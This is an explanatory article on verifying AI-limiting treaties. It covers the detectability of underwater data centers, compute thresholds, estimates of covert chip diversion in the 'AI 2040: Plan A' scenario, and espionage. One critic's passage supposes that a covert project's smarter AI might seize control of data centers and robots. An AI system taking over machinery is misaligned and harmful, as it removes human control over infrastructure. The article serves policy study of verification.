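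Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, including power for networking and other equipment. Existing undersea cables can carry that much power, and seawater would cool the cluster.

Repairs are the main difficulty with running an AI cluster in sealed pods on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures grew in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many of the fixes involve unplugging a part or cleaning a fiber-optic connection, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. A government could install many spare parts and connections, but they would be expensive and it would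 still lose time.

Teague and colleagues then worked out what monitors could detect. For heat, they estimated how much the cluster would warm the water passing over it:

temperature rise = heat released per second ÷ (heat capacity of a cubic meter of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of water that mixes).

In a calm lake, 150 megawatts of heat would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or by about 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. Temperatures in the calmer parts of the ocean naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C, so an unusually warm patch on a lake would be noticeable. In open coastal water, the current carries the heat away, and the warming would usually be too small to distinguish from natural variation.

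Sound carries further, but it is harder to interpret. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone might pick up a cluster's transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the suspected country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from its coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so monitors would also need sonar images of the seabed to confirm the source. A treaty would probably have to grant them the right to take those images. The paper gives all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

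They are more confident about construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skill in making pressure hulls. About 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle a large power cable. Those ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped. Tracking ships would miss a cable laid before anyone was watching, though repair ships would probably have to keep returning to the site.

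Teague and colleagues conclude that a government is more likely to hide a data center underground or inside an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed. That seems right, though not very reassuring, because construction on the seabed is very conspicuous, while trucks arriving at a warehouse attract no attention.

### Proposals to verify an agreement

Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit the training of powerful AI, and each would need a way to catch cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. They divide the work into stopping forbidden training at sites that inspectors already monitor, making sure that new chips go only to those sites, and finding chips hidden before the agreement began.

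Inspectors could probably monitor sites and track new chips. At a monitored site, they could install cameras and power meters, rerun a sample of the declared work and, as a last resort, switch the chips off. New chips come from so few factories that inspectors could follow each one from production to installation.

Finding chips that are already hidden is the hardest part. Six of the eight proposals would use satellites, five would protect whistleblowers, and two include no method of searching for hidden sites. If inspectors kept good track of new chips, they would need to search only for hidden chips made before the agreement started, and those would slowly wear out.

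How easily a government could hide a banned training run also depends on the limits that the proposals would set. Three of them would ban runs above 10^25 or 10^27 operations, and a fourth would ban runs above 10^24. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take more than three years to reach 10^27, and a real training run would take longer. Only a site large enough for satellites to find could therefore break a 10^27 limit quickly. But 10,000 H100s at full speed could reach 10^25 in about 12 days. The strictest proposal would also monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which are hundreds of times smaller than anything satellites can reliably pick out.

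Detection will probably get harder. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so limits on computing would have to fall, and better chips fit more computing into smaller buildings. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites. Some researchers would therefore rather track chips than search for buildings. Each chip could report its rough location, for example, although anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the report.

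### The covert project in *AI 2040*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, best known for its *AI 2027* forecast, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan has to work even if one side cheats, so the team estimated how large a covert Chinese project could be.

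The two governments would jointly control new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both could audit. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast about the plan, report that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

The team's main estimate, with 80 percent confidence, is that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing if it began a year before the deal and both governments acted competently. This range comes from a passage in the team's supplement, which a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the team. The commenter gives the middle estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate covers what China could take "without the US getting unambiguous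 evidence of violation", so American officials might well have strong suspicions. Nuclear programs often went years between first suspicion and proof.

The 1.5 million figure does not account for the chance that someone finds the project. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029. The world then has about 200 million, and about half of them go to AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the computing power of the open research effort. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the team calculated a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

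Alexander also writes that the governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of the team's range, so it is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

The range also assumes much better records than the public has today. Koopmanschap and Barten's million missing chips are about 5 percent of current chips, more than three times the team's upper figure. Not all of those chips are hidden, and two governments working together could learn far more than Epoch AI can. But the range would be too low if the governments started the deal with records like today's public ones.

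The team thinks governments could catch a covert project after it had diverted the chips, as well as during the diversion. By 2040 in the scenario, they are very confident that no covert project exists, because of reliable lie detectors and better ways of monitoring AI. Nobody has shown that either will work well enough, so this confidence depends on technology that may not arrive. Even without that technology, the team thinks other governments would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, but they are less sure of that.

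*Additional research for Plan A* says that many members of the team "had different intuitions" about covert projects and that they are still substantially uncertain. It calls for more research on how to prevent, deter and detect such projects.

### What critics say

Several critics think computing power is the wrong thing to measure. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover a far more efficient way to train AI, which could run on modest hardware, so a few hidden chips might be enough. Another commenter pointed out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents would match more than a million human brains, on a common estimate of the brain's computing power.

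According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, sudden leaps of this kind seem to have been rare at computing levels far below the frontier. That is a reasonable starting point, but it describes a period when the largest AI projects kept growing and researchers had little reason to use less computing power. Plan A deliberately slows algorithmic progress because new ideas spread to a covert project much more easily than chips do.

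Other critics think the team worries too much. One guessed, without a calculation, that spies would have a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project, and he expected the other side to bomb it. He doubted that any government would try, since those that had signed such a deal would be afraid of AI themselves. He also thought that most of the chips would fail within about five years and that a hidden project would struggle to replace them. If he is right about the chips, a project that started with 1.5 million would shrink steadily during the decade it needed.

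The same critic argued for destroying the factories that make advanced chips instead of monitoring them. Under Plan A, the world would be full of data centers and robots, and a covert project that built a smarter AI might take control of them. With far fewer machines, a cheater would have to build an industry in plain view before it could use its advantage. One of the scenario's authors answered that a small hidden project would matter more if the factories were destroyed, because nobody else would be making progress.

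Inspectors also have to judge whether a gap in the chip records is a clerical error or a sign of a secret program. Governments have misread such clues in both directions with Iraq, missing much of its secret nuclear weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War and wrongly concluding before the 2003 invasion that it had active weapons programs.

### Learning about a project from the inside

Human sources can reveal a secret project even if its location is unknown. Soviet intelligence learned of the Allied bomb project from people who worked on it, while Germany, which had no such sources, missed it. Human sources can also report what a project is for, which satellite images can't show.

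There is little public evidence about how well a secret government AI project would resist spies, so most assessments are about American companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that, without a large investment in security now, the United States could be racing for superintelligence with hardware and software that China has compromised. It says the companies' laboratories cannot adopt the security they need, for cultural and economic reasons. Because the paper warns about the future and argues for a new, far more secure project, it is weak evidence of how far China has already penetrated the laboratories.

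In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. He started copying files in May 2022, and Google discovered it at the end of 2023. Ding took information about chips and data centers, so a foreign government could learn from someone like him how much computing power a company was assembling. But Google was not hiding that it was building AI, and a state project would screen its staff more strictly, although strict screening did not keep spies out of the Manhattan Project.

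*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical surveillance cheap, but will also flood intelligence agencies with false information and perhaps weaken the security of electronic communications. It therefore expects trusted human sources inside organizations to become more important. The article also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their sources, which would make recruiting riskier.

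Penetrating a rival's AI project also helps a government hide its own. The Emerging Technology Observatory finds that the Chinese military is buying AI models that developers trained on American chips or distilled from American models. Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing one's output. A covert project that started from a stolen or copied model would need fewer chips, so it would leave fewer traces for satellites and customs officials to find.

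Intelligence agencies may keep a spy's report to themselves for a long time to protect the source, as they have with evidence about nuclear programs. A rival government could therefore know about a covert AI project for years while the public and most other governments did not.
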